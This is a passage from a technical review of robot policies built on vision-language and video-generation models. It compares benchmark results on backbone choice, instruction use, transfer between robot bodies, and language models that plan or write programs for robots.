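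The connection between the backbone and the action expert mattered just as much. In the policies listed in the table, the expert works alongside the backbone and shares its attention at every layer. When Ye and colleagues let the expert read only the last layer of PaliGemma 2, success at picking fruit fell from 88% to 40%, and success at folding shirts fell to zero. Switching to a better VLM but connecting it badly could easily produce a worse policy.

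A policy may not even need a VLM to match policies that have one. In *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a 417-million-parameter policy from a pretrained image encoder and a small pretrained text encoder, which don't interact until the action head combines them. On 18 simulated kitchen tasks, it succeeded 55.6% of the time, compared with 56.9% for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and 54.6% for π0.5, which are seven to nine times larger. On three real furniture-assembly tasks, it succeeded 66.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for GR00T and 63.3% for π0.5. It also computes its next movements in 6 milliseconds, while the other two take 52 and 103.

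Sun and colleagues then changed only the text encoder. Without any instruction, the policy succeeded 11.3% of the time. It reached 47.8% with BERT, an early text encoder, and 55.6% with the more recent NeoBERT. With the language model from PaliGemma 2, which has about 12 times as many parameters as NeoBERT, it reached 55.0%. Better language processing helped only up to a point, presumably because the instructions were short and in ordinary English. Training the image encoder on robot data instead of freezing it added 23 points, which agrees with VLM4VLA.

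This suggests that learning from images and text together adds little when the robot repeats tasks from its training data. No test involved a new object or a new kind of task, where RT-2 gained most from its VLM. Both encoders are pretrained, so the result isn't evidence against pretraining.

Ishitoya, Siburian and colleagues (2026), in *CLAP*, isolated the effect of size better than the other studies, by training Qwen3.5 models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters with one recipe. They compared two ways of writing movements. One uses only numbers, much as RT-2 did. CLAP first writes a short description, such as "move forward 3 cm, tilt right 1 degree, close gripper", and then the numbers. They tested the policies on LIBERO and on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, their positions, the wording or the task:

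| Backbone | LIBERO, numbers only | LIBERO, with description | LIBERO-PRO, numbers only | LIBERO-PRO, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 76.1% | 89.6% | 34.5% | 40.0% |
| 2B | 75.9% | 90.8% | 32.9% | 44.0% |
| 4B | 64.2% | 84.9% | 30.6% | 41.5% |

When the models had to produce only numbers, larger backbones made worse policies. Ishitoya and colleagues suggest that a larger VLM has a stronger tendency to produce language, so forcing it to produce strings of digits does more damage. A simpler explanation is that all three sizes had the same short training, and the largest may have needed more. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiments with text, by contrast, the pretrained weights of the smallest models adapted badly.

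The description improved models of every size, but much of its benefit doesn't depend on words. For the 2B model, a numeric list of the planned displacements raised LIBERO success to 88.7%, close to the 90.8% with an English description. A string of random words of the same length reached only 79.0%.

On a real robot arm, a larger model did help. With descriptions, the 2B policy succeeded in 60% of 20 attempts and the 0.8B policy in 35%. With unfamiliar objects added to the table as distractions, the 2B policy stayed at 60% and the 0.8B policy fell to 10%.

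### Policies that ignore the instruction

A better language model can't help a robot that doesn't use language. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) trained a policy on images alone and tested it on 24 simulated tabletop tasks. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same policy with instructions.

The cause lies in how people collect robot data. An operator usually sets up a scene and repeats one task in it many times, so the picture gives the task away. If every scene with a closed cabinet comes with the instruction to open it, a policy can learn to open cabinets without reading anything. Lian and colleagues express this as an inequality, where v is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the movement:

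I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the information that the instruction and the movement share beyond what the image contains. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. If the image determines the instruction, the right side is zero, so the left side must be too, and training does not require the policy to connect words with movements. If ten instructions are equally likely in the same scene, the right side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the policy has to use the instruction to choose the correct movement.

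How much the policy depends on instructions varies across the four parts of LIBERO. On three of them, it scored 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% without instructions, compared with 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% with them. On the fourth, LIBERO Goal, where one scene allows several tasks, it scored 9.8% without instructions and 97.4% with them. LIBERO Goal has ten tasks, so 9.8% is about what a policy would score by picking one at random.

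This helps explain VLM4VLA's results. A policy without instructions reached 86.0% on Libero-Long, which leaves little room for a backbone that understands language better to improve the score. In Calvin, the robot has to follow five different instructions in the same scene, and general ability did predict success. SimplerEnv doesn't fit this explanation. The policy trained on images alone scored close to zero on it, yet general ability still didn't predict success.

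LangForce is also the name of the remedy, which changes the training but keeps the data and the backbone. The policy processes each demonstration twice. In one pass, the tokens that feed the action head come before the instruction, so they can draw only on the image. In the other they come after it and can use both. An added objective rewards the policy when its representation of the movement makes the instruction easier to predict than the image alone does:

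log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

This raised success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5% with the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen backbone. In tests with a real arm picking up vegetables, successes rose from 71 to 97 in 120 attempts. The 11-point gain on SimplerEnv is larger than the 9-point difference between the 2B and 8B Qwen3-VL models in VLM4VLA. Apparently, the policy had not been using much of what the existing VLM could contribute.

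### Policies that choose the right object and fumble it

Other failures happen after the policy has understood the instruction. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built 50 simulated tasks with unfamiliar objects, reworded instructions and distracting items. They recorded whether the gripper came close to the correct object (which they call a correct intention), whether it grasped the object, and whether it finished the task.

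| Policy | Correct intention | Correct grasp | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, with robot pretraining | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| π0, without robot pretraining | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |
| Octo Base, no VLM | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% |

The policies with a VLM usually go to the right object and then often fail to complete the task. The measure of intention is loose, since a gripper can pass near an object by accident. Octo's low scores can't be attributed only to its lack of a VLM, because Octo is also a much smaller model and was not fine-tuned for these scenes.

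The pretrained version of π0 approaches the right object in 84.5% of attempts and succeeds in 30.4%, so it succeeds in about 36% of the attempts in which it approaches the right object. If a better backbone understood every instruction and always chose the right object, but the movements stayed the same, overall success would rise only from 30% to roughly 36%. Most of the possible improvement for this policy is therefore in execution.

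A stronger backbone could help much more when the instruction is hard, provided that it keeps its understanding through robot training. Some tasks describe an object indirectly, such as a rabbit's favourite vegetable, and add a misleading object nearby. On these tasks, π0 approached the right object only 38.9% of the time and succeeded 10.6% of the time. By the same calculation, perfect understanding would raise success to about 27%.

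Fang and colleagues found that a better backbone often doesn't make a better robot policy. Adding a phrase about what not to pick up reduced π0's rate of correct intentions from 95.9% to 71.9%, although PaliGemma, the model π0 was built from, had shown considerable understanding of similar instructions posed as questions. When the instruction was to move orange juice and an orange lay nearby, every policy they tested often went for the wrong object.

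### Video-generation models as backbones

A VLM learns to describe what is in a picture, but its training doesn't require it to predict what happens when a gripper closes on a cup. Video-generation models have to learn how things move, so researchers have begun to build policies on them and call these policies world-action models. During training, the backbone learns to generate the next frames of a robot recording, while an action expert uses the backbone's internal representation to predict movements. Some of these policies also generate a short video while the robot is running and choose movements to match it, which is slow. Others, such as FastWAM, generate video only in training.

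On RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two arms, the video-based policies Motus and LingBot-VA have published scores of 87.8% and 92.2%, compared with 62.2% and 79.8% for π0 and π0.5, which are built on vision-language models. The policies also differ in their training, so these scores don't show how much of the gap is due to the backbone.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, gave different backbones a common training objective. Their policies don't generate any video. A small added network looks at the backbone's representation of the current frame and predicts an encoding of a frame recorded moments later. With ĝ for the prediction, g for the actual encoding and λ for a fixed weight, the loss is

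L = L_action + λ × (1 − cos(ĝ, g))

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, so a perfect prediction adds nothing to the loss. After training, the researchers remove the added network.

| Backbone | Type | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2, 5B | Video generator | 98.2% | 64.5% | 91.4% |
| Ovis-U1, 1.1B | Image generator | 96.8% | 79.9% | 89.9% |
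| Qwen3.5, 2B | VLM | 96.6% | 81.1% | 89.8% |

On RoboTwin, the gap between the video-based policy and the VLM-based one shrinks to under 2 points. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies the lighting, camera, wording and other conditions, the VLM-based policy leads by 17 points. Most of that lead comes from tests with moved cameras, where it succeeded 80.8% of the time and the video-based policy 25.4%. Surprisingly, the video-based policy did better when the instructions were altered, succeeding 92.6% of the time against 71.7%.

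Pretraining matters for video backbones too. When the Wan policy started from random weights, its success rate on LIBERO fell from 97.7% to 84.4%. The future-frame objective also improved the VLM-based policy, from 77.0% to 81.1% on LIBERO-Plus, so VLMs can gain some of the benefits of video models. The comparison between video models and VLMs doesn't isolate the type of pretraining, because the backbones also differ in size and in how they connect to the action expert. All the tests were in simulation.

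A policy can also use both kinds of model. Ye and colleagues added a video model to their VLM-based policy to provide a picture of the expected next state and an estimate of progress. Success on a gift-wrapping task rose from 0% to 80%. If such results hold up, better video generation could improve robots even when language models improve little.

### Whether a weak correlation rules out transfer

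The collapse without pretraining shows that a great deal transfers from language models to robots through the weights. VLM4VLA's correlation among nine pretrained models can't measure that contribution, because all nine have it. The correlation is relevant only to the marginal gain from a better backbone, and it could understate that gain for several reasons. VLM4VLA therefore doesn't establish that progress in language models no longer reaches robots through the weights.

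Correlations shrink when the items compared are similar. If r is the correlation over a wide range of models, and the tested models have only a fraction u of that range's spread in ability, the expected correlation among them is

r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

For instance, a correlation of 0.7 across the full range of models falls to about 0.24 if the tested models have a quarter of the spread. VLM4VLA covers mostly models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, far below the frontier. The ScaleVLA comparison, which went up to 552 billion, found a lead of 38 points when demonstrations were scarce. But a narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because the same nine models produced a correlation of 0.84 on Calvin.

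Testing in simulation is a less convincing explanation for why better backbones don't reliably help. Ye and colleagues found no consistent gain from larger backbones on real robots, and Sun and colleagues' small policy kept up with VLM-based policies on real robots too. The choice of tasks probably matters more than whether they are run in simulation or on real robots. Most of these tests use short commands and tasks from the training data, neither of which requires much language ability.

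The most important objection is that robot training overwrites much of what makes one VLM better than another, so a stronger VLM may lose its advantage when it is converted into a policy. Lian and colleagues found that their baseline policy answered a mathematics problem with gibberish, although its backbone could solve the problem before conversion. Ishitoya and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the original and converted models on ordinary questions about images. On a scale where 0 means identical and 0.69 means no overlap, the policy trained on bare numbers scored 0.65 and CLAP scored 0.52.

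If this explanation is right, larger backbones should help more when the conversion method preserves their abilities, and there is a little evidence that they do. In a variant of CLAP, Ishitoya and colleagues hid some of the earlier movement numbers from the model during training, so that it had to rely more on the image, the instruction and the description. Success on LIBERO-PRO then rose with backbone size, from 34.8% to 41.6% to 44.8%. The gain from a better backbone therefore depends partly on the conversion method and could grow without further progress in VLMs. Using a frontier model without conversion avoids the loss of abilities. For converted models, a convincing test would need backbones much larger than CLAP's 4 billion parameters, a conversion method that preserves their abilities, and instructions that the robot can't guess from the image.

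## Transfer between robot bodies

A robot policy can learn from other robots as well as from a vision-language model (VLM). In cross-embodiment training, roboticists train one policy on data from several robot bodies. If this works well, a robot could do a task that nobody has demonstrated on it.

### Why one robot's commands fail on another

When a robot arm swings around a single joint, its tip moves a distance equal to the arm's length times the angle in radians. To move the tip 3 cm, a 30 cm arm has to turn 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees), while a 60 cm arm has to turn only 0.05. If the longer arm receives the shorter arm's command, its tip moves 6 cm and misses the target.

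Real arms often have six or seven joints. For small movements, the gripper's displacement Δx depends on the change in the joint angles Δq:

Δx = J(q) × Δq

The matrix J depends on the lengths of the arm's segments and on its current posture q, so it differs between arms. If the robot's geometry is known, software can calculate the joint angles needed for a desired gripper movement, which is called inverse kinematics.

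This solves only part of the problem. Cameras sit in different places on different robots, and a wrist camera mostly shows the robot's own gripper, which looks different on every robot. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that similar-looking motions can have different consequences once the robot touches something.

According to the same survey, how hard a "zero-shot" result (success without any training examples of the tested case) is to achieve depends on what the training data left out. Getting a familiar robot to do a new task is much easier than controlling a robot that was absent from training.

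### Ways to share data

The simplest approach is a common action format. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) converted every robot's commands into the seven numbers that RT-2 uses for the gripper's position, rotation and opening. But some datasets recorded positions and others speeds, and the axes pointed in different directions, so the same seven numbers could move two robots quite differently.

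Engineers can also give each robot its own input and output layers around a shared network. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) compared several designs for connecting different bodies to one network and found that training on all the robots together did about as well as training on each dataset separately. The layers for a new robot need training before they can control it.

A third approach represents motion in a learned space that all the bodies share. In *Cross-Hand Latent Representation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the policy predicts a code for the movement, and a separate decoder for each robot hand turns the code into joint commands. The policy can then attempt a task with a hand that never performed it in training. *KITE* (2026) uses a code for the intended contact with the object and trains each decoder from the robot's geometry alone, so a new body needs no demonstrations. *EXE* (2026)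 uses language to give similar codes to movements with the same meaning, even when two bodies follow different paths.

Finally, a policy can learn to describe movements in ordinary language, as LAP-3B does.

### Open X-Embodiment

The Open X-Embodiment collaboration pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. O'Neill and colleagues used data from nine robot arms to retrain two Google policies, RT-2 and RT-1, the small policy without a VLM. The retrained versions are called RT-2-X and RT-1-X.

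Pooling helped most where data was scarce. On five small datasets, RT-1-X had a mean success rate 50% higher than RT-1 trained on each dataset alone. The two networks have the same design, so the additional data explains the gain. On large datasets, however, pooling made RT-1 worse:

| Test robot and place | RT-1, one dataset | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm, Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
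| WidowX arm, Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that RT-1-X was too small to absorb so much varied data. RT-2-X avoided the loss, but it clearly beat the single-dataset RT-1 in only one of the three tests. RT-2-X's advantage over RT-1-X could come from its size, its VLM or both, as in the original comparison of RT-1 and RT-2.

The most impressive result concerns skills that the Google robot's own data lacked but the WidowX data contained. O'Neill and colleagues tested these skills on the Google robot, and also ran the RT-2 tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and environments:

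| Policy | Robot data | Starting weights | Skills from WidowX data | Unfamiliar surroundings and objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, 55B | Google robot | VLM | 27.3% | 62% |
| RT-2-X, 55B | Pooled | VLM | 75.8% | 61% |
| RT-2-X, 55B | Pooled, without the WidowX dataset | VLM | 42.8% | 54% |
| RT-2-X, 5B | Pooled | VLM | 48.7% | 47% |
| RT-2-X, 5B | Pooled | Random | 0% | 1% |

Data from other robots nearly tripled success on these skills, and removing the WidowX dataset eliminated most of the gain. But the pooled data did not change how well RT-2 handled unfamiliar objects and surroundings, presumably because the VLM already provided that ability.

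### Writing movements in ordinary language

In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to describe its movements in words. A script generates the descriptions from the demonstrations. For example, if a gripper moves 4.2 cm forward, 0.3 cm left and 2.8 cm down over the next 16 time steps, then closes (invented numbers), the target text is "move forward 4 cm; move down 3 cm; close gripper". The script gives only the net movement, rounded to whole centimetres and degrees, so it omits the 0.3 cm leftward movement.

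The resulting policy, LAP-3B, combines π0.5's design with knowledge insulation, but its backbone learns to predict the descriptions instead of FAST tokens. The action expert still produces the movements, 25 times per second, so the descriptions affect the robot only by shaping the backbone during training.

Zha and colleagues compared this with three policies that had the same design and robot data but different backbone training. One predicted FAST tokens, as π0.5 does. Another wrote the movements as digits. In the third, the backbone had no text or tokens to predict, and only the action expert learned from the movements. They tuned the training settings of all three.

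They then tested the policies on three robots not used in training: a Franka arm with an unfamiliar gripper and camera mount, a six-jointed YAM arm, and a Kinova arm. Each robot made 20 attempts at each of two tasks, such as pulling a tissue from a box or pouring from a bowl. LAP-3B succeeded in just over half the attempts, about twice the rate of the best comparison policy. Five publicly released policies, including versions of π0.5, never succeeded on these robots.

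The digit-writing policy failed even on the robot it had trained on, because it learned to predict almost no movement. The other two policies moved in sensible directions but imprecisely. On the tissue task, the policy without any text or tokens often grabbed the box. In a separate test on recordings from unseen robots, LAP-3B's predicted movements had an error of 0.151, compared with 0.168 for the FAST policy and 0.189 for the policy without text or tokens.

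LAP-3B also learned to control new robots from fewer demonstrations. It needed about 2.5 times fewer than the comparison policies to get halfway through hanging a roll of tape on a rack. Training the model to describe how a robot had moved between two images further raised its success on two of the unseen robots.

This is good evidence that the way a policy represents movement affects how well it transfers. It is weaker evidence that the words themselves matter, since the descriptions are also much simpler than the movements they summarise. No comparison policy predicted the net movement as a short list of numbers instead of words. In the CLAP experiments on a single body, such a list gave most of the benefit of an English description.

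The training data also had little variety in robots. Zha and colleagues took about 85% of their training samples from DROID, a dataset recorded on one type of robot, a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper. LAP-3B therefore didn't need an even mixture of many bodies to work on new ones. But one of the three new robots was also a Franka arm, and all three were single-arm robots.

### An independent test of LAP

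Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026), in *Cloak*, argue that a robot's appearance is the larger obstacle, and that LAP's tests largely avoided it because the grippers looked alike. Their method, Cloak, calculates where the gripper appears in the wrist camera's image and hides that region from the policy. They fine-tuned π0.5 this way on DROID, then used inverse kinematics to convert its commands for each new robot. Each policy made 48 attempts per robot and received partial credit for completing part of a task:

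| Robot | π0.5 with converted commands | LAP | Cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training robot, no conversion needed | 89.3% | 87.9% | 88.0% |
| Same arm, new gripper | 69.0% | 60.9% | 85.1% |
| New arm and gripper | 69.5% | 68.5% | 86.3% |
| Same arm, five-fingered hand | 54.4% | 60.2% | 81.8% |

On the three new bodies, LAP averaged 63% and π0.5 with converted commands averaged 64%, so describing movements in language had no visible advantage over ordinary geometry. Hiding the gripper raised π0.5's average to 84%. These results are consistent with LAP's advantage over comparison policies trained on the same data, because π0.5 had learned from far more robot data than LAP. But describing movements in language is only one way to transfer to new bodies, and it wasn't the best one here.

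Cloak used the five-fingered hand like a two-fingered gripper, so the result doesn't cover tasks that need all the fingers.

### New tasks on a familiar robot

Google DeepMind reported a different kind of transfer in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). One policy controlled three robots: the two-armed ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms and the Apollo humanoid. The training data included all three, but the researchers tested each robot on tasks that only another robot had demonstrated. For example, ALOHA, whose own data came mostly from tabletops, had to hang tools on an upright panel, a task only the Franka arms had demonstrated. Ten such tasks tested transfer from the Franka arms to ALOHA.

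The policy uses a training recipe called motion transfer, which is meant to align the movements of different bodies. Google DeepMind hasn't explained the recipe in detail, but it compared training on data from one robot, from all three, and from all three with motion transfer. The effect depended on how much data the robot already had. ALOHA had plenty, and adding the other robots' data did little for it, but motion transfer helped. The Franka arms had a moderate amount and gained from both. The humanoid had the least and gained the most from the other robots' data, but motion transfer added less, perhaps because the humanoid's body is so different.

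Physical Intelligence reported the clearest numerical result in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), which tested a policy on folding a T-shirt with a pair of large UR5e industrial arms. All of its laundry training data came from other robots, mostly small, light ones. The policy succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who were also folding shirts with the UR5e for the first time.

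Operators of the small robots usually approached the cloth with a tilted gripper, but π0.7 grasped it from directly above, which suits the UR5e's larger arms better. It had training data from the UR5e on other tasks, so it may have combined a grasp from one robot with a folding sequence from another. An image-generation model also helped by producing pictures of what the next step should look like on the UR5e. The experiment shows strong transfer between bodies, but it doesn't measure what the language backbone contributed.

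### Learning from people

Researchers can treat a person as one more body. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, recorded people doing tasks while wearing a camera on their head and one on each wrist. Software tracked 17 points on each hand and converted the motion of the palm and two fingers into gripper movements. It is hard to tell from video how tightly a hand is closed, so the policy learned to open and close the gripper from robot data alone.

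The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on equal parts human and robot data, using three to five hours of human recordings per task. In each test, the robot needed something that only the human data showed:

| Task | Shown only by people | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The test home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
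| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The scores measure success for the first two tasks, correctly placed objects for the table, and sorting accuracy for the eggs. For the eggs and the dresser, human recordings were nearly as useful as a similar amount of data from the robot itself. For clearing a table, human data alone led to a score of 25%, compared with 65% for data from the target robot. Data from a different robot, a UR5, also helped less than data from the target robot, so in this respect human data was like data from another robot.

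### Language backbone or diverse robot data

Diverse robot data might make this sharing possible by itself, or it might depend on the VLM. Testing this properly takes four policies, with and without VLM pretraining and with and without other robots' data. Let S(v, r) be the success rate, where v is 1 if the policy starts from a VLM and r is 1 if it learns from other robots. The VLM makes sharing more effective if

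S(1,1) − S(1,0) > S(0,1) − S(0,0)

None of these studies reports all four results for the same network, but several vary one factor.

Kareer and colleagues kept the VLM fixed and varied the robot pretraining. Human video didn't help when the policy had no robot pretraining, or only a quarter of the full variety of scenes and tasks. It clearly helped at three quarters or more, and adding data from other kinds of robot increased the gain further. As pretraining became more varied, the policy's internal representations of human and robot data went from separate clusters to overlapping ones. The VLM alone was therefore not enough for the policy to learn from human video, though a policy without robot pretraining may perform too poorly overall to benefit from it.

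*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) found a similar pattern on a two-armed robot in unfamiliar places. Two policies that started from a VLM and trained on about 500 hours of that robot's data made almost no progress on the tasks. The better of the two reached 27.4% after also training on thousands of hours from other robots.

Data from other robots doesn't always help, though. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), π0.5 reached 60% on a chess task after training on 10,000 demonstrations, and so did the same network without robot pretraining. *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* (2026) reports that training on varied tasks from the target setting worked better than pretraining on many robots, with 38% against 20% on one simulated task and 39% against 18% on another. As with pretrained backbones, the benefit seems to shrink when there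 is plenty of relevant data.

The evidence from varying the VLM is less clear. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, the 5-billion-parameter network scored 48.7% on the borrowed skills with VLM pretraining and 0% without it. Other robots' data therefore can't have raised the score of the network without pretraining. But that network also scored 1% in the other test, so it had failed to learn much, and its 0% is weak evidence about sharing between robots in particular.

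Transfer between robot bodies doesn't require a vision-language model. RT-1-X used a pretrained image encoder and a pretrained text encoder but no vision-language model, and training on data from other robots still helped when data for the target robot was scarce.

Transfer doesn't require a language-model backbone at larger scale either. DreamZero, the policy in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, is built on a video-generation model. It improved after training on 12 to 20 minutes of video of people or another robot, and it adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of data. Video generators also learn from captions, so language may still have contributed.

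Language can still make sharing between robot bodies more efficient. In LAP, policies were compared using the same VLM and robot data, and changing only what the backbone had to predict roughly doubled success on new bodies. Language also helped in *UniWAM* (2026), but robot data accounted for most of the improvement. Adding language supervision about the physical task raised average success in simulation from 46.5% to 51.7%, and pretraining then raised it to 71.3%. In a separate comparison, pretraining on robot data alone reached 67.5%, and adding questions and answers about images left the average almost unchanged at 67.1%.

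Taken together, these results suggest that diverse robot data does most of the work and that a VLM can help a policy use it.

### Why this says little about transfer from text

A UR5e arm can learn to fold a shirt from other robots' recorded demonstrations of grasping and moving cloth. This is evidence of generality within robotics, because the policy has learned something about the task that doesn't depend on one set of joints. Demonstrations can therefore remain useful when the hardware changes. The generality is limited, though, since most tests involve arms with simple grippers.

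The same result is only weak evidence that knowledge passes from text to movement. The folding skill was already in the robot data, and a language model may have contributed only the meanings of "fold" and "shirt", or a convenient way to represent motion. A company could improve transfer between bodies by collecting more varied demonstrations, even if language models stopped improving.

Better evidence would be a finding that a stronger VLM makes other robots' data more useful. Zha and colleagues found some evidence of this, though it is weak. They trained backbones of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and larger models predicted movements better when they learned from descriptions in words. With FAST tokens, the improvement stopped early and then reversed. But the team measured prediction error on held-out samples from the training mixture, which contained the same robots, so the larger models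 might not do better on a new body.

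## Language models as planners and program writers for robots

Turning a vision-language model (VLM) into a robot policy overwrites part of what the model had learned. Engineers can avoid that loss by leaving the language model unchanged and using it only to decide what the robot should do. Other software provides the skills that move the robot. These can be trained policies that each handle one short task, or a conventional program that plans a path for the arm. The language model either picks skills from a list or writes a program that calls them.

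An engineer can swap in a newer language model without retraining anything else, so the effect of a better model is fairly easy to measure.

### Choosing a skill that is useful and possible

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, a Google system for a wheeled kitchen robot with one arm. The team defined 551 short skills, such as "pick up the sponge", and used the ones that worked best. The planner was PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that processed only text, not images of the room. If a user mentions a spilled drink, such a model might suggest a vacuum cleaner even though the robot can't use one.

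SayCan therefore doesn't let the model answer freely. It takes each skill on the list and computes how probable the language model finds that skill's description as the next step. It then multiplies this by an estimate of whether the robot would succeed:

score = P(skill is useful | instruction and earlier steps) × P(skill succeeds | current situation)

The second factor comes from a value function, a network that predicts from the camera image whether a skill will work. It learned to do this by trial and error in a simulator.

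Suppose the user says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and no sponge is in view. These numbers are invented:

| Skill | Useful | Will succeed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Find a sponge | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Go to the trash can | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

With the language model's scores alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge it can't see, but the combined score is higher for looking for one. Once the robot has found it, SayCan adds that step to the text and scores every skill again. Picking up the sponge might now score 0.70 × 0.85, or about 0.60, the highest of any skill. The loop ends when "done" scores highest. In the real kitchen, the robot found a sponge, picked it up and brought it to the user, presumably so the user could do the wiping.

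Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged separately whether each plan was right and whether the robot carried out the instruction. PaLM planned 84% correctly and the robot completed 74%. Without the value function, correct plans fell to 67%. When the researchers gave each whole instruction to the policy that moves the robot, with no language model to break it into steps, the robot completed none.

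They then replaced PaLM with FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model, and left the robot's skills as they were:

| Type of instruction | PaLM: planned | PaLM: completed | FLAN: planned | FLAN: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Vague about the object | 67% | 47% | 60% | 53% |
| Vague about the action | 100% | 93% | 80% | 67% |
| Spelled out | 93% | 87% | 100% | 87% |
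| Dependent on the robot's situation | 64% | 55% | 64% | 55% |
| Written by the public | 87% | 87% | 73% | 67% |
| Many steps | 73% | 47% | 47% | 33% |
| All | 84% | 74% | 70% | 61% |

Changing the language model raised the completion rate by 13 points. Ahn and colleagues call this the first time that an improvement in language models produced a similar improvement in robotics. The results for each instruction type are rough because each has only 11 to 15 instructions, but it makes sense that PaLM brought no gain when the user had already spelled out the steps.

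PaLM and FLAN also differ in their training data, so size may not explain the gain. In a separate text-only planning test, PaLM with 62 billion parameters did almost as well as PaLM with 540 billion.

### Writing a program

A fixed list of skills has no good way to express "a bit to the right" or "until you see the apple". Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had a language model write a short Python program instead. The prompt names the available functions and gives a few examples of instructions with matching programs. For an instruction to keep moving a red block to the right until it has passed a blue bowl, the program might look like this, in simplified form:

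```
while position("red block").x < position("blue bowl").x:
    move("red block", right=0.05)
```

The function `position` runs an object detector on the camera image and returns coordinates in metres. The function `move` runs a human-written routine that picks up an object and puts it down. The program checks the positions again after each move, so it reacts to where the objects actually are. If the model calls a function that doesn't exist, the system prompts the model to write that function too.

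Liang and colleagues compared this with CLIPort, a policy that had trained on 30,000 demonstrations, and with a language model that planned in plain English. The tests used a simulated arm with coloured blocks and bowls:

| Tasks | CLIPort | Plans in English | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many steps, familiar | 79% | 86% | 97% |
| Many steps, new | 0% | 64% | 80% |
| Precise positions, familiar | 97% | not possible | 89% |
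| Precise positions, new | 0% | not possible | 62% |

The trained policy was best at precise placement it had practised and useless at new instructions, which the program writer usually handled.

Better language models also wrote better robot code. On 37 programming problems about geometry and control, a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solved 3% and a 175-billion-parameter one solved 68%. OpenAI's Codex, which had trained on code, solved 81%, or 95% when it could define its own helper functions. This test didn't involve a robot. On a robot, the program is limited by the detector's output and the supplied routines, so the 97% in the table partly reflects the quality of the supplied pick-and-place routine.

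### Removing the human-made parts

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, measured how much the supplied functions matter. They released 187 simulated tasks and used seven of them for CaP-Bench, a comparison of 12 language models that included Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The seven tasks were lifting a cube, stacking cubes, restacking them, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, and two jobs for a pair of arms. Each model made 100 attempts per task in each of these settings:

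| Setting | Functions supplied | Source of object positions | Feedback between attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Human-made macros | Simulator, exact | None, one program only |
| S2 | Human-made macros | Camera | None, one program only |
| S3 | Basic functions with examples of use | Camera | None, one program only |
| S4 | Basic functions | Camera | None, one program only |
| M1 | Human-made macros | Camera | Printed output and error messages |
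| M2 | Human-made macros | Camera | The same, plus images |
| M3 | Human-made macros | Camera | The same as M1, plus a written description of the scene |
| M4 | Basic functions with examples of use | Camera | The same as M3 |

A macro might return the position of "the red cube" in one call. With basic functions, the model has to write that step itself. It calls SAM3, a network that outlines a named object in an image, looks up the distance to those pixels from a depth camera, and converts pixels to metres. If a pixel lies at horizontal position u, the image centre is at c, the distance is Z and the camera's focal length is f (in pixels), the sideways position is

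X = (u − c) × Z / f

For a point 100 pixels to the right of the image centre, at a distance of 0.6 m and with a focal length of 600 pixels, X is 0.1 m. A sign error would send the gripper to the wrong side of the table.

Success rose steadily from S4 to S1 as people supplied more of the solution. At S4, the hardest level, the best models averaged just over 30%, according to the project's web page, *LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks*. Programs that seven of the researchers wrote with the same functions averaged 88.5%. The researchers had an advantage, because they could test and debug their programs before the scored attempts, while each model had to get its program right the first time.

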